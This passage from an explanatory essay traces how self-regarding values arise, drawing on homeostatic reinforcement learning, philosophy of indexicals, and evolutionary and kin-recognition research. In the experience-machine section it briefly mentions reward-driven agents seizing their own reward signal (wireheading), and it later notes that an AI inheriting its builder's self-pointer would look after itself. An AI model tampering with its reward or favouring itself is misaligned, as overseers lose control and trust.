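Keramati and Gutkin match animal behaviour better by making n larger than m and both larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the distance, so the meal that takes the eater from 80 to 95 is worth 400 − 25 = 375. A meal of the same size is worth 1,600 − 625 = 975 to someone who starts at 60. This fits the observation that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If the eater at 80 is also 40 units short of water, thirst dominates the drive and the value of the meal drops to about 49. A stranger's starvation does not change the meal's value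 to the eater.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, if an animal discounts future rewards, the behaviour that maximises its total reward also minimises its total deviation from the set points. An animal that pursued only reward would therefore keep its own body near the set points, without needing any idea of whose body it was. The proof fails if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, because the animal could then stray as far from the set points as it liked and make up for it at any time.

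Hutter asked whether an agent can learn self-preservation or has to have some of it built in. Keramati and Gutkin's simulations suggest that it can learn much of it. One simulated animal began 30 units from its set point, not knowing which actions were harmful. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units away. Among 100,000 such animals, simulated for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Every step away from the set point was punishing, so the animals turned back long before they reached a dangerous extreme. But each step moved them by only one unit, which gave them plenty of warning. Hunger and cold usually give warning too, but a fall from a cliff can kill an animal before it has learned to avoid cliffs.

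An animal also has to estimate a meal's benefit before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it uses taste and smell, and they cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one. For one group the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it put the same amount directly into the stomach. Only the first group learned to peck the yellow key, although the water benefited both groups' bodies equally. Conversely, animals seek out saccharin although it contains no calories. Animals thus learn to pursue a signal that usually, but not always, accompanies their own welfare.

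Researchers have since applied the theory to the brain's response to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating over longer periods. The theory covers only a single animal's own needs, so the zero reward for meeting a stranger's needs follows from its equations, not from an experiment. Zero is too low for people, since both Engel's dictators and Lockwood's volunteers did something for strangers. Something must connect other people's welfare to the giver's reward, and empathy is the obvious candidate.

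### From food to money and reputation

Most of what adults want for themselves has little direct connection with blood sugar. Keramati and Gutkin note that older theories of drive could not explain why money motivates people, since money doesn't reduce any bodily need. Learning explains it, because things that predict a reward become valuable themselves.

The same rule describes learning in Lockwood's task, where each outcome moves an expectation part of the way towards what happened. Suppose a child exchanges a coin for a sweet worth 15. With a learning rate of 0.4, the coin's value rises from 0 to 6 after the first exchange, 9.6 after the second and 11.76 after the third, and it keeps approaching 15. The coin can then act as a reward itself. If a neighbour pays a coin for an errand, errands become valuable, and so does a reputation for doing them well. If delay reduces the value by a tenth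 at each step, the coin settles at 13.5, the errand at about 12.2 and the reputation at about 10.9. Fear can spread in the same way, for example from the dentist's drill to the waiting room.

Each of these values still depends on one body. A coin in another child's pocket buys this child no sweets, and another child's reputation brings him no errands, so neither gains value for him in this way. Children could all follow the same rule and each become attached to their own money and good name, without their genomes specifying either.

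Learned values can also fade. When the green key stopped delivering water, the animals gradually stopped pecking it. A child whose coins no longer bought anything would presumably lose interest in them.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described an imaginary machine that could give its user any experience. The user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that people would have good reason to refuse to use it, because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

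An agent that valued only its own perceptions should agree to enter Nozick's experience machine. Hutter expected that AIXI would probably avoid drugs because they would kill it and so reduce its long-term reward. A machine that guaranteed a full lifespan would remove that objection. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* warns that reward-driven agents may take over their own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading, and entering Nozick's machine amounts to the same thing. If most people would turn the machine down, their values are not like AIXI's.

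Refusing to enter the machine is imperfect evidence, however, because someone might expect it to break down or might just dislike giving up a familiar life. It would help to also ask whether a person who learned he had been in the machine all along would leave. If he chose to stay, he would seem to value familiarity more than contact with reality.

A defender of the perception theory could also reply that the thought of floating in a tank while believing in imaginary friends may be unpleasant *now*, and that people refuse in order to get rid of that feeling. This may correctly describe how the decision happens, but it gives up the claim that people care only about their own experience. If that were all they cared about, the prospect of a lifetime of excellent experiences should not be unpleasant. It is unpleasant because the friends would not exist. As May warned with the steamship, a feeling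 can drive a choice without being its goal.

If Turner is right, an inborn dislike of false experience is also an unlikely explanation. In his view, no inherited circuit could detect thoughts about tampering with one's own reward or about the difference between reality and simulation. The dislike would then have to be learned.

### Caring about what happens after one's death

The other difficulty is explaining why people make wills and buy life insurance. A father who pays for insurance will never perceive the cheque his daughter receives. AIXI's sum of rewards ends at rₘ, so AIXI gives no weight to anything after its last cycle. Keramati and Gutkin's animals likewise have no drive to reduce once they are dead.

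A father who buys life insurance may be paying for peace of mind while he is alive. But most fathers would probably be appalled if someone offered them a cheaper pill that gave them the same peace of mind by making them falsely believe they were insured, as the commenter with the duck pond would be.

The best reply for the bodily account is that learned values can come to be about the world. Experience changes AIXI's beliefs about which program produces its rewards, but AIXI always maximises the same sum. In a person, experience also changes what has value. Once coins matter to a child, she can want a coin without working out what sensations it will lead to. A father who has come to value his daughter's safety can compare the futures he expects, and in the future where he takes the pill, she is poor. He also falsely believes in that future that she is safe, but he didn't learn to value that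 belief.

Past rewards alone do not determine whether a person learns to value an object or the sensation it produces. A child who has eaten a hundred sweets has also had a hundred sweet sensations, and could have come to value either. One reason to expect the child to value the object is that objects predict future reward better than sensations do. A coin in a drawer still buys sweets, and a child who stopped caring about it whenever it was out of sight would often miss out on them. This is only a tendency, and some people may come to value the feelings instead. They should be more willing to get into Nozick's tank. Turner noted that people value real things such as dogs and family, even though on his account inherited reward responds only to crude sensory signals. He regarded how this happens as an unsolved puzzle.

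The reply also helps explain why concern for the time after death doesn't fade as the animals' interest does in a key that no longer gives water. The animals stopped pecking because repeated pecks brought no water. A person who makes a will can't learn in the same way that its results bring him nothing, because he is dead by the time it takes effect. While he lives, his daughter's safety stays connected with things he enjoys.

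Some of this concern is for oneself. People want to be remembered kindly after their death, and some leave money for a monument with their name on it. The nervous-system answer can explain how such a person first came to care about his good name, which once brought him work and company. But it can't explain the monument by what he will feel when he sees it, because he will be dead. He values how one particular person will be remembered, so his brain must have some way of picking out that person that doesn't depend on future pleasure or pain.

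## Pointing to oneself without a description

The person who wants a monument may be able to pick himself out without describing himself. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* suggested that a brain could contain a pointer to its owner, a short instruction that identifies something by its relation to the instruction's own location.

He compared it to a file offset, a number that gives the position of a piece of data in a file. Suppose a computer's memory holds the number 5,000, and a letter to the bank begins 5,000 characters into a file on that computer. On another computer, with a different file, the same number leads to something else, perhaps the middle of a recipe. But if someone takes the first computer to another country, the number still leads to the letter. The number contains no information about the letter, and it works only while it is in the same machine as the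 file.

An inherited instruction to look after "the body that contains this instruction" would work in the same way. Every newborn could have an identical copy, and each copy would refer to a different newborn. A girl who inherited the instruction from her mother would not be born with a special concern for her mother, whereas she would be if she had inherited a description of her mother.

Identical twins could therefore carry the same instruction and still favour different people. If a surgeon could swap the twins' instructions, each twin would still favour himself, because the instruction refers to whoever carries it. If each twin instead carried a detailed description of himself, the swap would make each favour his brother.

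The pointer's main advantage is that it can stay the same from one generation to the next. An identifying number could also be short, since 33 binary digits are enough to give each of eight billion people a different one, which is very little next to a genome. But every child would need a new number, and the child's brain would need some way of telling whose number it was.

A pointer also picks out the right thing when one's beliefs about that thing are wrong. Elsewhere in the discussion, a reader claimed that nobody can build another person's real preferences into their own, only an estimate of them. Another replied that a pointer to those preferences would be enough, and that the difference between a pointer and an estimate shows when the estimate turns out to be wrong. Concern for oneself works the same way. A woman who finds out that she has been wrong about her own date of birth still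 believes that the person she has been looking after is herself.

### The shopper and the two gods

The philosopher John Perry argued in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) that no description can replace the word "I". He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Finally Perry realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own trolley.

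Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Only his new belief, "I am making a mess", explains why he stopped. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have given him a reason to check his trolley only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

A longer description doesn't help. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket, in which case the description would have been wrong even though "I am making a mess" was still true.

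Perry was writing about belief, but his argument applies equally to desire. Even if a newborn inherited a perfect description of itself and a wish for the person described to be fed, it would still need something to connect that person with the mouth it can cry with. With that connection, it might not need the description.

Perry's solution was to separate the state a believer is in from what the believer believes. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, which leads each of them to check their own trolley, but each has a belief about a different person. Likewise, two hungry twins can be in the same state but want different people to have the last piece of toast.

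Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, went further and imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows what both gods do, but not which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

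The example works for desire as well. Suppose both gods like their world exactly as it is and don't care which god they are. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would gain a new desire without wanting the world to be different, because the world he already wants has a god there. Self-regard includes preferences like this, about which person in the world one is.

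Lewis also discusses Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac Perry invented in an earlier paper. Lingens is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself without knowing it is about him. He wants to get out, and if he learned that some lost amnesiacs find the exit and others don't, he would want to be one who does. He wants this without knowing who he is, so his concern for himself doesn't depend on knowing that the biography describes him.

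### A utility function with a centre

A world-determined utility function normally assigns one number to each possible world. Lewis describes a problem with this that the philosopher W. V. Quine had noticed. A cat running from a dog wants to be on a roof and fears being in the dog's jaws. But a possible world could contain two similar cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. Whether the cat should want or fear this world depends on which cat it would be.

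As a remedy, Quine considered marking a point in each world, the centre of gravity of the cat's pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. Lewis suggested marking an inhabitant instead. A world with a marked inhabitant is a centred world. Lewis thought decision theory would need very little change to accommodate this. An agent would assign probabilities and utilities to centred worlds, and everything else would stay the same.

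Self-regard then takes only one line to write. Let W be a world, i the person at its centre, and uᵢ(W) that person's welfare in it. Let c be the weight of anyone else's welfare when one's own counts as 1:

U(W, i) = uᵢ(W) + c × (the total welfare of everyone else in W)

There is self-regard whenever c is less than 1. Suppose two campers, Ann and Ben, have one blanket between them. Whoever has it to themselves has a welfare of 10 and the other has 2, while sharing gives them 8 each. With c at 0.5, the utilities are:

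| World | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Utility with Ann at the centre | Utility with Ben at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has the blanket | 10 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Ben has the blanket | 2 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| They share it | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Both would rather share than have the whole blanket. If sharing is impossible, each wants the blanket for themselves. If c falls below one third, each prefers keeping the blanket to sharing it. At c = 0.25, for example, keeping it is worth 10.5 and sharing it is worth 10.

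Ann and Ben have the same utility function. If it gave only one number to each world, they would have to agree on who should get the blanket. To make them disagree, somebody would have to know which camper was which, and give Ann a function that favoured Ann and Ben one that favoured Ben. With centred worlds, one function is enough for everyone.

### Somebody "that happens to be myself"

The commenter who proposed the pointer noted that an agent could care about the welfare of a particular individual without being that individual, and could still be reflectively consistent. Wei Dai held that selfishness also required that the individual "happens to be myself". One reader joked that he had formally defined selfish to mean selfish.

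The extra words do make a difference, though Ann's choices alone would never reveal it. Suppose somebody builds a machine to look after Ann. It ranks the three worlds in the table as Ann does, so its choices about the blanket would match hers. But if Ben received a copy of the machine's utility function, he would give the blanket to Ann. If he received a copy of Ann's, he would still want the blanket for himself, because he already has the same function.

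One reader asked what would happen if a selfish agent, Ann, wrote an AI to care about her, since the two would share a goal. They would share it only if Ann changed her values before copying them into the AI. An exact copy of her pointer to herself would refer to the AI, which would then look after itself. She would have to replace the pointer with a description of herself, or with a different pointer that leads from the AI to its builder.

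The distinction also affects the one reflectively consistent design on Wei Dai's list, the agent with a fixed self-description. The commenter thought a pointer was a reasonable description of oneself, since it refers to every detail of a particular person without listing any. If he was right, people could have this design from birth. But a pointer can replace a fixed description only while it keeps leading to the same individual, which it may not do if someone duplicates that individual.

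### The dispute over essential indexicals

Some philosophers deny that people need indexical thoughts to act. Ruth Millikan argued in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that people generally don't have to take an indexical's relation to its object into account when they act. The word "I" refers to whoever says it, but someone reaching for a cup doesn't need to know who is speaking to judge how far away the cup is.

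Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attacked Perry's argument at greater length in a 2013 book. According to *The Inessential Indexical*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they argued that Perry had shown only that replacing an indexical with another expression can spoil an explanation of an action. Replacing a name can do the same. If Lois Lane runs to the door because she believes Superman is there, saying that she believes Clark Kent is there doesn't explain her hurry, although they are the same man. Few people would conclude from this that thoughts about Superman are a special kind of thought.

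Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, use the example of François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. On the usual account, he has to believe that he is François and that he himself is about to be shot. Cappelen and Dever think he needs neither belief. On their account, he ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that ducking under the table will save François.

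This account has to explain why these thoughts make François, rather than somebody else, duck. In one of Cappelen and Dever's models, people form many intentions but carry out only those that match an action they can perform. A friend across the room may also intend that François duck, but the friend can't perform that action, so nothing happens.

Cappelen and Dever's other examples include Robbie, a robot whose map of the world shows Robbie as just another object, labelled R. To put a book on a table, Robbie finds the book nearest to R and reduces the distance between that book and R. Robbie never needs to think "I am R". Cappelen and Dever accuse their opponents of assuming that whatever an action depends on must also be represented in the mind. A baseball player's path to a falling ball has to satisfy an equation about the ball's angle of elevation, but the player doesn't need any beliefs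 about the equation.

Stephan Torre, one of the critics Cappelen and Dever answer, defends indexical thoughts with another example involving a fire. When David's trousers catch fire, he drops to the ground and rolls, while Susan, who sees it happen, runs for the extinguisher. David and Susan seem to agree about the facts, so Torre concludes that they act differently because their beliefs differ in content. Cappelen and Dever reply that even if this were right, it would not show that every possible action needs first-personal thoughts, which is the claim they deny. Their model also suggests a simpler explanation, that the two act differently because David can roll David and Susan can't.

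This approach explains François's ducking more easily than his self-regard. Cappelen and Dever start from his desire that François not be shot, but if he cares more about François than about the other people in the room, that also needs explaining. An adult may have learned to care about the person with that name, but this can't explain self-regard in a newborn, who hasn't learned any names yet.

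Robbie has the same problem, as we can see if a factory builds a thousand Robbies with the same program. If the program gave one fixed position for R, 999 robots would reach for their books as if from the wrong place. The factory could give each robot a different serial number and a way to find it on the map, but that would again be an inborn description. Instead, it could program each robot to put R at the position given by its own satellite receiver. R would then work as a pointer, even though it looks like any other label on the map.

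Cappelen and Dever could accept this, because they allow an agent's physical construction to play this role without any thought about it. Perry could accept it too. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he complains that readers took him to claim that people need indexical words in an inner language, when he meant that an indexical can be essential for conveying information. Jane does not need an inner word for "now" when her meeting starts, but telling a colleague that it starts now lets him understand why she dashes off. If she had said "at noon", he would have known only that she would leave at some time that day.

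Derek Ball argues in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* that if the mind is a kind of computer, there can be no indexical thoughts. His conclusion would not rule out an inborn pointer, because a pointer doesn't have to be a thought.

### What does the pointing

A number in a computer's memory is a file offset only if some program uses it as one. Likewise, an inborn pointer needs something in the nervous system that follows it to the right person. The comparison with a computer doesn't show what that is.

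Perry suggests that perception and action may be enough, without a description of oneself. A man in a bar sees a waiter put down a full mug of beer, and so learns that there is a beer in front of him. He reaches out, lifts the mug to his lips and drinks, and the beer nourishes him rather than the man at the next table. If someone else made the same movements with a beer in another bar, that person would get the drink. Perry calls this design efficient because it could work in millions of creatures that each had to act in a different place.

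If this is right, there may be no separate pointer for a neuroscientist to find. The nerves would do the pointing by carrying signals from one body to one brain and commands back to the same body. But these connections don't explain why the man drinks the beer himself, since he could use the same arm to pass it to a thirstier neighbour. Something must also give extra weight to that body, and bodily reward is one way to do it.

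It is also unclear whether the pointer would pick out a body, a brain or a stream of experience. This makes no difference in ordinary life, because the three go everywhere together, but it matters for conjoined twins who share part of a body. An instruction to look after the body that contains it might lead both twins to the same body, so it could not explain why one twin might mind her own headache more than her sister's. An instruction tied to the pain that reaches a particular brain could explain that difference.

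Other cases suggest that the brain is not the right answer either. Someone who sees no benefit in forty years of dreamless coma, even with a healthy body and brain, seems to care about experience. Lewis raises another possibility with a man who lies awake wondering what time it is. The man knows that he is awake for the whole night, so Lewis concludes that what lacks knowledge is the man at a particular moment. If a pointer picked out only the man at that moment, his concern for himself the next morning would need a separate explanation.

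None of these answers explains by itself why anyone wants a monument, which may outlast the person's body, brain and experience. But a pointer can combine with a belief. A child who learns that she is the one people call Ann Smith has a reason to care what they say about Ann Smith, just as Perry had a reason to check his trolley once he realised that he was the one spilling the sugar. Her name and history can then matter to her even when she thinks about a time when she will feel nothing.

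If so, a false belief should direct the same concern to the wrong person. Lewis discusses another of Perry's characters, Heimson, a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson would probably take bad reviews of Hume's books personally. The soldier in *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) has the opposite problem. He performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory through an injury. He would presumably still drink when thirsty, but praise for the hero would mean no more to him than praise for a stranger until somebody convinced him that he was the hero.

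## How natural selection favours individuals it cannot describe

Natural selection can supply a newborn's pointers and the wiring for its rewards without containing any information about that particular newborn. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked Wei Dai in a comment whether he had considered evolution, and supported the question with a small model.

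### Survival as a filter

Armstrong imagined a population of agents that each either die without reproducing or leave a single descendant and die at once, so no agent ever has living relatives to help. Each agent has some effort to spend on raising or lowering its own chance of survival or anyone else's, and all agents are equally good at this. They have no goals and don't interact in any other way. At the start they follow many different rules, so some protect themselves, some protect a neighbour and some attack one.

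Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents protect themselves and have a 0.9 chance of surviving each round. The other 900 help and harm one another in ways that cancel out, and each has a 0.6 chance. After five rounds, about 59 self-protectors and 70 others remain. After ten rounds, about 35 self-protectors and 5 others remain. Most of the survivors now protect themselves, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

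Armstrong accepted that a few small groups whose members protected each other might also survive, but he expected them to be unstable. Suppose two agents spend all their effort protecting each other. While both are alive, each has a 0.9 chance of surviving each round, the same as a self-protector. When one dies, the other keeps trying to protect it, and its own chance drops to 0.6. After three rounds, a member of the pair has a 0.67 chance of being alive, compared with 0.73 for a self-protector. The pair does even worse if its members sometimes help the wrong agent, or are less good at helping others than at helping themselves.

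This explains why people might be selfish, but Wei Dai asked how their selfishness works. Armstrong replied that a utility function "with an index pointing to myself" was less mysterious because it could arise from starting preferences that had no such index.

The phoenix rule makes it hard to see whether selection favours an indexical rule or a description. Suppose each agent has a number, and agent 417 follows the rule "protect agent 417". If its one descendant takes over its number, this rule works as well as "protect whoever follows this rule", and selection favours both equally. But suppose agent 417 leaves two descendants, 902 and 903. If they inherit the numbered rule, both waste their effort on a dead parent. If they inherit the other rule, each protects itself. So once agents can have several descendants, selection favours the indexical rule over the description. Armstrong was probably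 right about where the index comes from, though his model doesn't show it.

Wei Dai's question still remains open, because the survivors might follow an inborn pointer, feel pain from only one body, or just have good reflexes. Selection would favour them equally if they protected themselves equally well. But selection can also protect against dangers that kill an animal before it can learn from them. A family line whose members happen to keep away from cliff edges will outlast one whose members don't.

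### Helping relatives

Real animals do have living relatives, who carry copies of many of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours helping them. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same rare gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a woman has one fewer child because she helps her brother, who has three more. Since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, a gene that leads people to give such help will spread. If she gives the same help to a first cousin instead, rb is only 0.375, and the gene will die out.

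Just as a gene can't describe the woman herself, it can't describe her brother, because the people who inherit it have different siblings. It has to work through some relation between the helper and the relative. Mateo (2004), in *Recognition systems and biological organization*, reviews several ways animals do this. Bank swallows, for example, treat any chick in their nest as their own until just before the chicks fledge, when they start to recognise their young individually. Mother Belding's ground squirrels will take in a strange pup left at the burrow entrance until their own pups are about 25 days old, when the pups come above ground and can mix with other litters.

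An instruction to care for any pup in one's own burrow works like the file offset. It fails only when a pup's location no longer indicates who its parents are, for instance because a researcher has moved it.

### Hamsters that may use their own smell

An animal could also learn its own smell and treat others as relatives to the extent that they smell similar. Biologists call this self-referent phenotype matching or, following Richard Dawkins, the armpit effect. It suits smell better than sight, since, as *Mandrill mothers associate with infants who look like their own offspring* (2022) points out, wild animals probably get few chances to see their own faces.

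*Kin recognition in golden hamsters* (1998) reported that hamsters distinguished the odours of kin from those of non-kin whether or not they had grown up with foster relatives in the nest. They may have done this by comparing each odour with their own. Jill Mateo and Robert Johnston tested this explanation in a study published in 2000. They moved hamsters to foster families within a few hours of birth (Kang 2002, Cornell Daily Sun). From then on, each hamster could smell only itself, an unrelated foster mother and her young.

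Several weeks later, when the females were sexually mature, the researchers offered them the scents of other hamsters, including their biological siblings and the foster siblings they had grown up with. According to IOL's *The armpit effect*, the scents of unrelated strangers clearly attracted them most. Hamsters scent mark both to threaten and to advertise for mates, and in other tests they did so more towards non-kin than towards kin. The fostered hamsters had not lived with their biological siblings since the day they were born, so their own smell was the obvious standard for recognising those siblings.

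That wasn't the only possible explanation, because the hamsters might have learned their family's smell before birth. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* attributes rats' recognition of kin to learning of this kind, since newborn rats prefer their own mother's amniotic fluid even after a Caesarean delivery. Mateo's own standard of proof is that an animal must grow up without meeting any cues from its relatives, only its own. Fostering a hamster a few hours after birth can't guarantee that. Johnston told the newspaper that the armpit effect was "extremely difficult to prove", though he thought his team had the best evidence for it.

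Changing an animal's own appearance is a more direct test. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests, so a young cowbird can't count on having its own kind around to learn from. In *Self-referent phenotype matching in a brood parasite* (2000), researchers used dye to change plumage colour and gave each young bird six choices between a dyed adult female and one of normal colour. The young birds preferred females coloured like themselves. This is good evidence that they used their own feathers as a guide, though they may have been recognising their species rather than their family.

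Not every species needs such a method. Some male bluegill sunfish guard nests, while others, called cuckolders, fertilise eggs in nests that aren't theirs. *Promiscuity drives self-referent kin recognition* found that the cuckolders' young, whose nestmates are mostly not close kin, compared others with themselves. The guarding males' young, who grow up mostly among close kin, did not discriminate among their nestmates. Damaraland mole-rats seem to rely on familiarity when they choose mates. In *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis* (2024), every female paired with an unfamiliar male had at least one litter, whether or not he was related to her, while females paired with males they had grown up with had none.

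Self-matching also faces a theoretical objection. Richard Alexander argued in 1990 that genes for it would be "genetic outlaws", which help copies of themselves at the expense of the rest of the genome. Other genes would therefore evolve to suppress them. Dawkins, Hamilton and others replied that if the genes that produce and detect the cues are spread throughout the genome, a close match on those cues indicates a close match across the whole genome, and all the genes benefit.

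If hamsters do compare others with themselves, then an animal can acquire a kind of self-description after birth by following an instruction that all hamsters share. But such a self-description can't be what makes an animal favour itself, because, like a description of its DNA, it would fit an identical twin almost as well. The hamster experiments also tested only responses to other hamsters, and an animal could compare others' smells with its own without giving itself any special weight.

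### How people recognise siblings

Researchers cannot ethically reassign human babies to see how they later treat their siblings, so Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, used questionnaires to look for the cues that predict concern for a sibling. They proposed that the brain estimates how closely related each familiar person is and uses the estimate to regulate generosity and prevent incest.

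Lieberman and colleagues expected two cues to matter. One was seeing one's own mother care for the other person as a newborn. This is strong evidence of kinship, but only older siblings can have it, because the younger ones weren't yet born. The other was the number of years spent living together in childhood. The researchers argued that children couldn't work out for themselves which cues indicate kinship, because they would already have to know who their relatives were. They concluded that the cues must be part of what people inherit.

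In the study of generosity, 154 people aged 16 to 21 reported how many favours they had done for each of their siblings in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Their answers covered 287 sibling pairs. People who lacked the first cue, such as younger siblings thinking about older ones, were more generous to siblings they had lived with for longer. For people who had the first cue, how long they had lived together made no difference.

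Among 128 pairs in which an older sibling was thinking about a younger one, the maternal cue had a correlation of 0.32 with generosity, and so accounted for about a tenth of the variation. This correlation fell only to 0.22 after allowing for years of living together. Years of living together had a correlation of 0.24 with generosity, which fell to 0.04 after allowing for the maternal cue.

The same pattern appeared in two other measures, disgust at the thought of sex with a sibling and moral disapproval of incest between siblings in other families. This makes it harder to attribute the results to the general warmth or stability of some families. Living longer with a sibling of the opposite sex also went with stronger disapproval of incest, but living longer with a sibling of the same sex did not.

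Another possible explanation is the age gap. A younger child usually lives longest with the sibling closest in age, who may be a better playmate. Lieberman and colleagues compared the number of years together with the sibling's age when they began living together, which equals the age gap for a child born into the household. When the maternal cue was absent, years together predicted generosity better.

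The measure of the maternal cue is weaker, because nobody checked what the participants had seen as children. Lieberman and colleagues counted the cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same biological mother. This was true of 84 per cent of older siblings. If the proportion was similar among the 128 pairs, the comparison depends on about 20 pairs without the cue. Many of these pairs were probably half-siblings, stepsiblings or children who had spent their early years apart, and such families may differ in other ways. Lieberman and colleagues acknowledged that the real causes could be unidentified cues that correlate closely with the two they measured.

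The number of years participants had lived with a sibling predicted their answers better than their beliefs about kinship did, and it predicted generosity even towards siblings they believed to be adopted or step-siblings. Earlier research on unrelated people raised together, some in communal nurseries and some as future spouses, had found that they married each other less often or had less successful marriages. Growing up together seems to have reduced their attraction to each other even though they knew they were not related.

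If this account is right, natural selection can make a child care about particular people it has to learn about. Starting from its own body, the child could identify its mother as the person who feeds and holds it, and then a sibling as the next baby she feeds and holds. This is a possible answer to Alex Turner's doubt that a genome could attach concern to learned ideas such as one's family.

### Why selection can stop short of complete selfishness

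Hamilton's rule already allows for sacrifices for relatives. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull published a more general result in 2013. Clavien and Chapuisat (2015) explain and criticise it in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*. In Alger and Weibull's model, people inherit utility functions rather than particular behaviours. They meet in pairs, choose what their utility function favours, and have more or fewer offspring depending on the payoffs. A utility function is stable if a rare mutant with a different one can't do better and spread.

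The stable function has two parts. Let u(x, y) be a person's own payoff from doing x when their partner does y. The person maximises

(1 − k) u(x, y) + k u(x, x)

The first part is what the person actually gets, and the second is what they would get if the partner acted the same way. Someone with a k of 0 is completely selfish, while someone with a k of 1 always does what would be best if both did it. This reminded Alger and Weibull of Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

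Selection favours the k that equals the index of assortativity, a measure of how much more often similar types meet than they would by chance. The index is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. Suppose almost everyone in a large population does y, and a rare mutant type does x. If the index is s, a mutant meets another mutant with probability s and otherwise meets one of the majority. Its average payoff is therefore (1 − s) u(x, y) + s u(x, x), which is what a person with k = s maximises. If the majority's action already maximises this payoff, no mutant can do better by acting differently.

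The prisoner's dilemma shows what this means in practice. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A completely selfish player always defects, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. With the new formula, the choice depends on k:

| Partner's choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating pays if |
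|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3(1 − k) + 3k = 3 | 5(1 − k) + k = 5 − 4k | k is above 1/2 |
| Defect | 0(1 − k) + 3k = 3k | (1 − k) + k = 1 | k is above 1/3 |

When k is exactly 0.5, cooperating with a cooperator is worth as much as defecting. Likewise, selection favours a rare defector among cooperators only if the index is below 0.5. At an index of 0.2, the defector averages 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, more than the cooperators' 3, so defectors spread. At 0.6, it averages only 2.6, because it meets other defectors more often. For full siblings, the index is 0.5, the same as their relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

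These figures assume that players can't choose at random. A player with a k of 0.5 who faces a cooperator would do slightly better by tossing a coin than by cooperating. The toss brings an average of 4 against a cooperator and would bring 2.25 if the partner also tossed a coin, so it is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2.25 = 3.125, compared with 3 for cooperating. If players can toss coins, k has to reach two thirds before full cooperation is the best choice.

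The partner's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, so k is not the weight that people give to others' welfare. A player with a k of 0.4 would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. A player who gave the partner's payoff a weight of w would cooperate with a cooperator when 3 + 3w was more than 5, so when w was above two thirds. The weight of about 0.39 that one can calculate from Engel's dictators is therefore not an estimate of k. In Alger and Weibull's model, functions that give others' welfare a fixed weight are unstable if they lead to different behaviour from the stable function.

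Clavien and Chapuisat suggest that k could equally represent a person's belief that the partner will act as they do, in which case it wouldn't measure morality at all. Someone with a k of 0.6 would make the same choices as someone who cared only about their own payoff and thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the partner would copy them. The result therefore establishes that some people who look less selfish could do well, but not that selection made people less self-regarding.

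The model also relies on strong assumptions. The population is infinite, people meet only in pairs, and nobody can change their utility function during their life. People can't see what kind of person they are dealing with, but they know how likely it is to be someone like themselves, and they settle at once on choices that are best replies to each other. The result can apply to inherited culture as well as genes, but Clavien and Chapuisat think the cultural version is less realistic, because people copy one another's values with many errors.

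Clavien and Chapuisat nevertheless accept the broad conclusion that complete selfishness is stable only if people meet entirely at random, which they rarely do. Family, class and work all bring similar people together. Strangers meet often too, so complete devotion to the common good should be just as unusual. They think people evolved to care about particular others, mainly children, romantic partners and long-term companions, whose welfare affected the carer's reproductive success. The carer doesn't need to know this. A parent who simply wants to help a crying baby will probably look after it more reliably than one who first works out what there is to gain.

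None of this determines what goes on in the brain. Alger and Weibull's result rules out utility functions that lead to different behaviour, so two people could act alike for different reasons and selection would not favour one over the other. Clavien and Chapuisat describe several possibilities. Adults might calculate that cooperation benefits them among people like themselves, or they might trust those who share their norms. Or childhood might be the important period, and infants who grow up among cooperative people could develop a lasting concern for others.

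## Whether concern learned from one's own body extends to others

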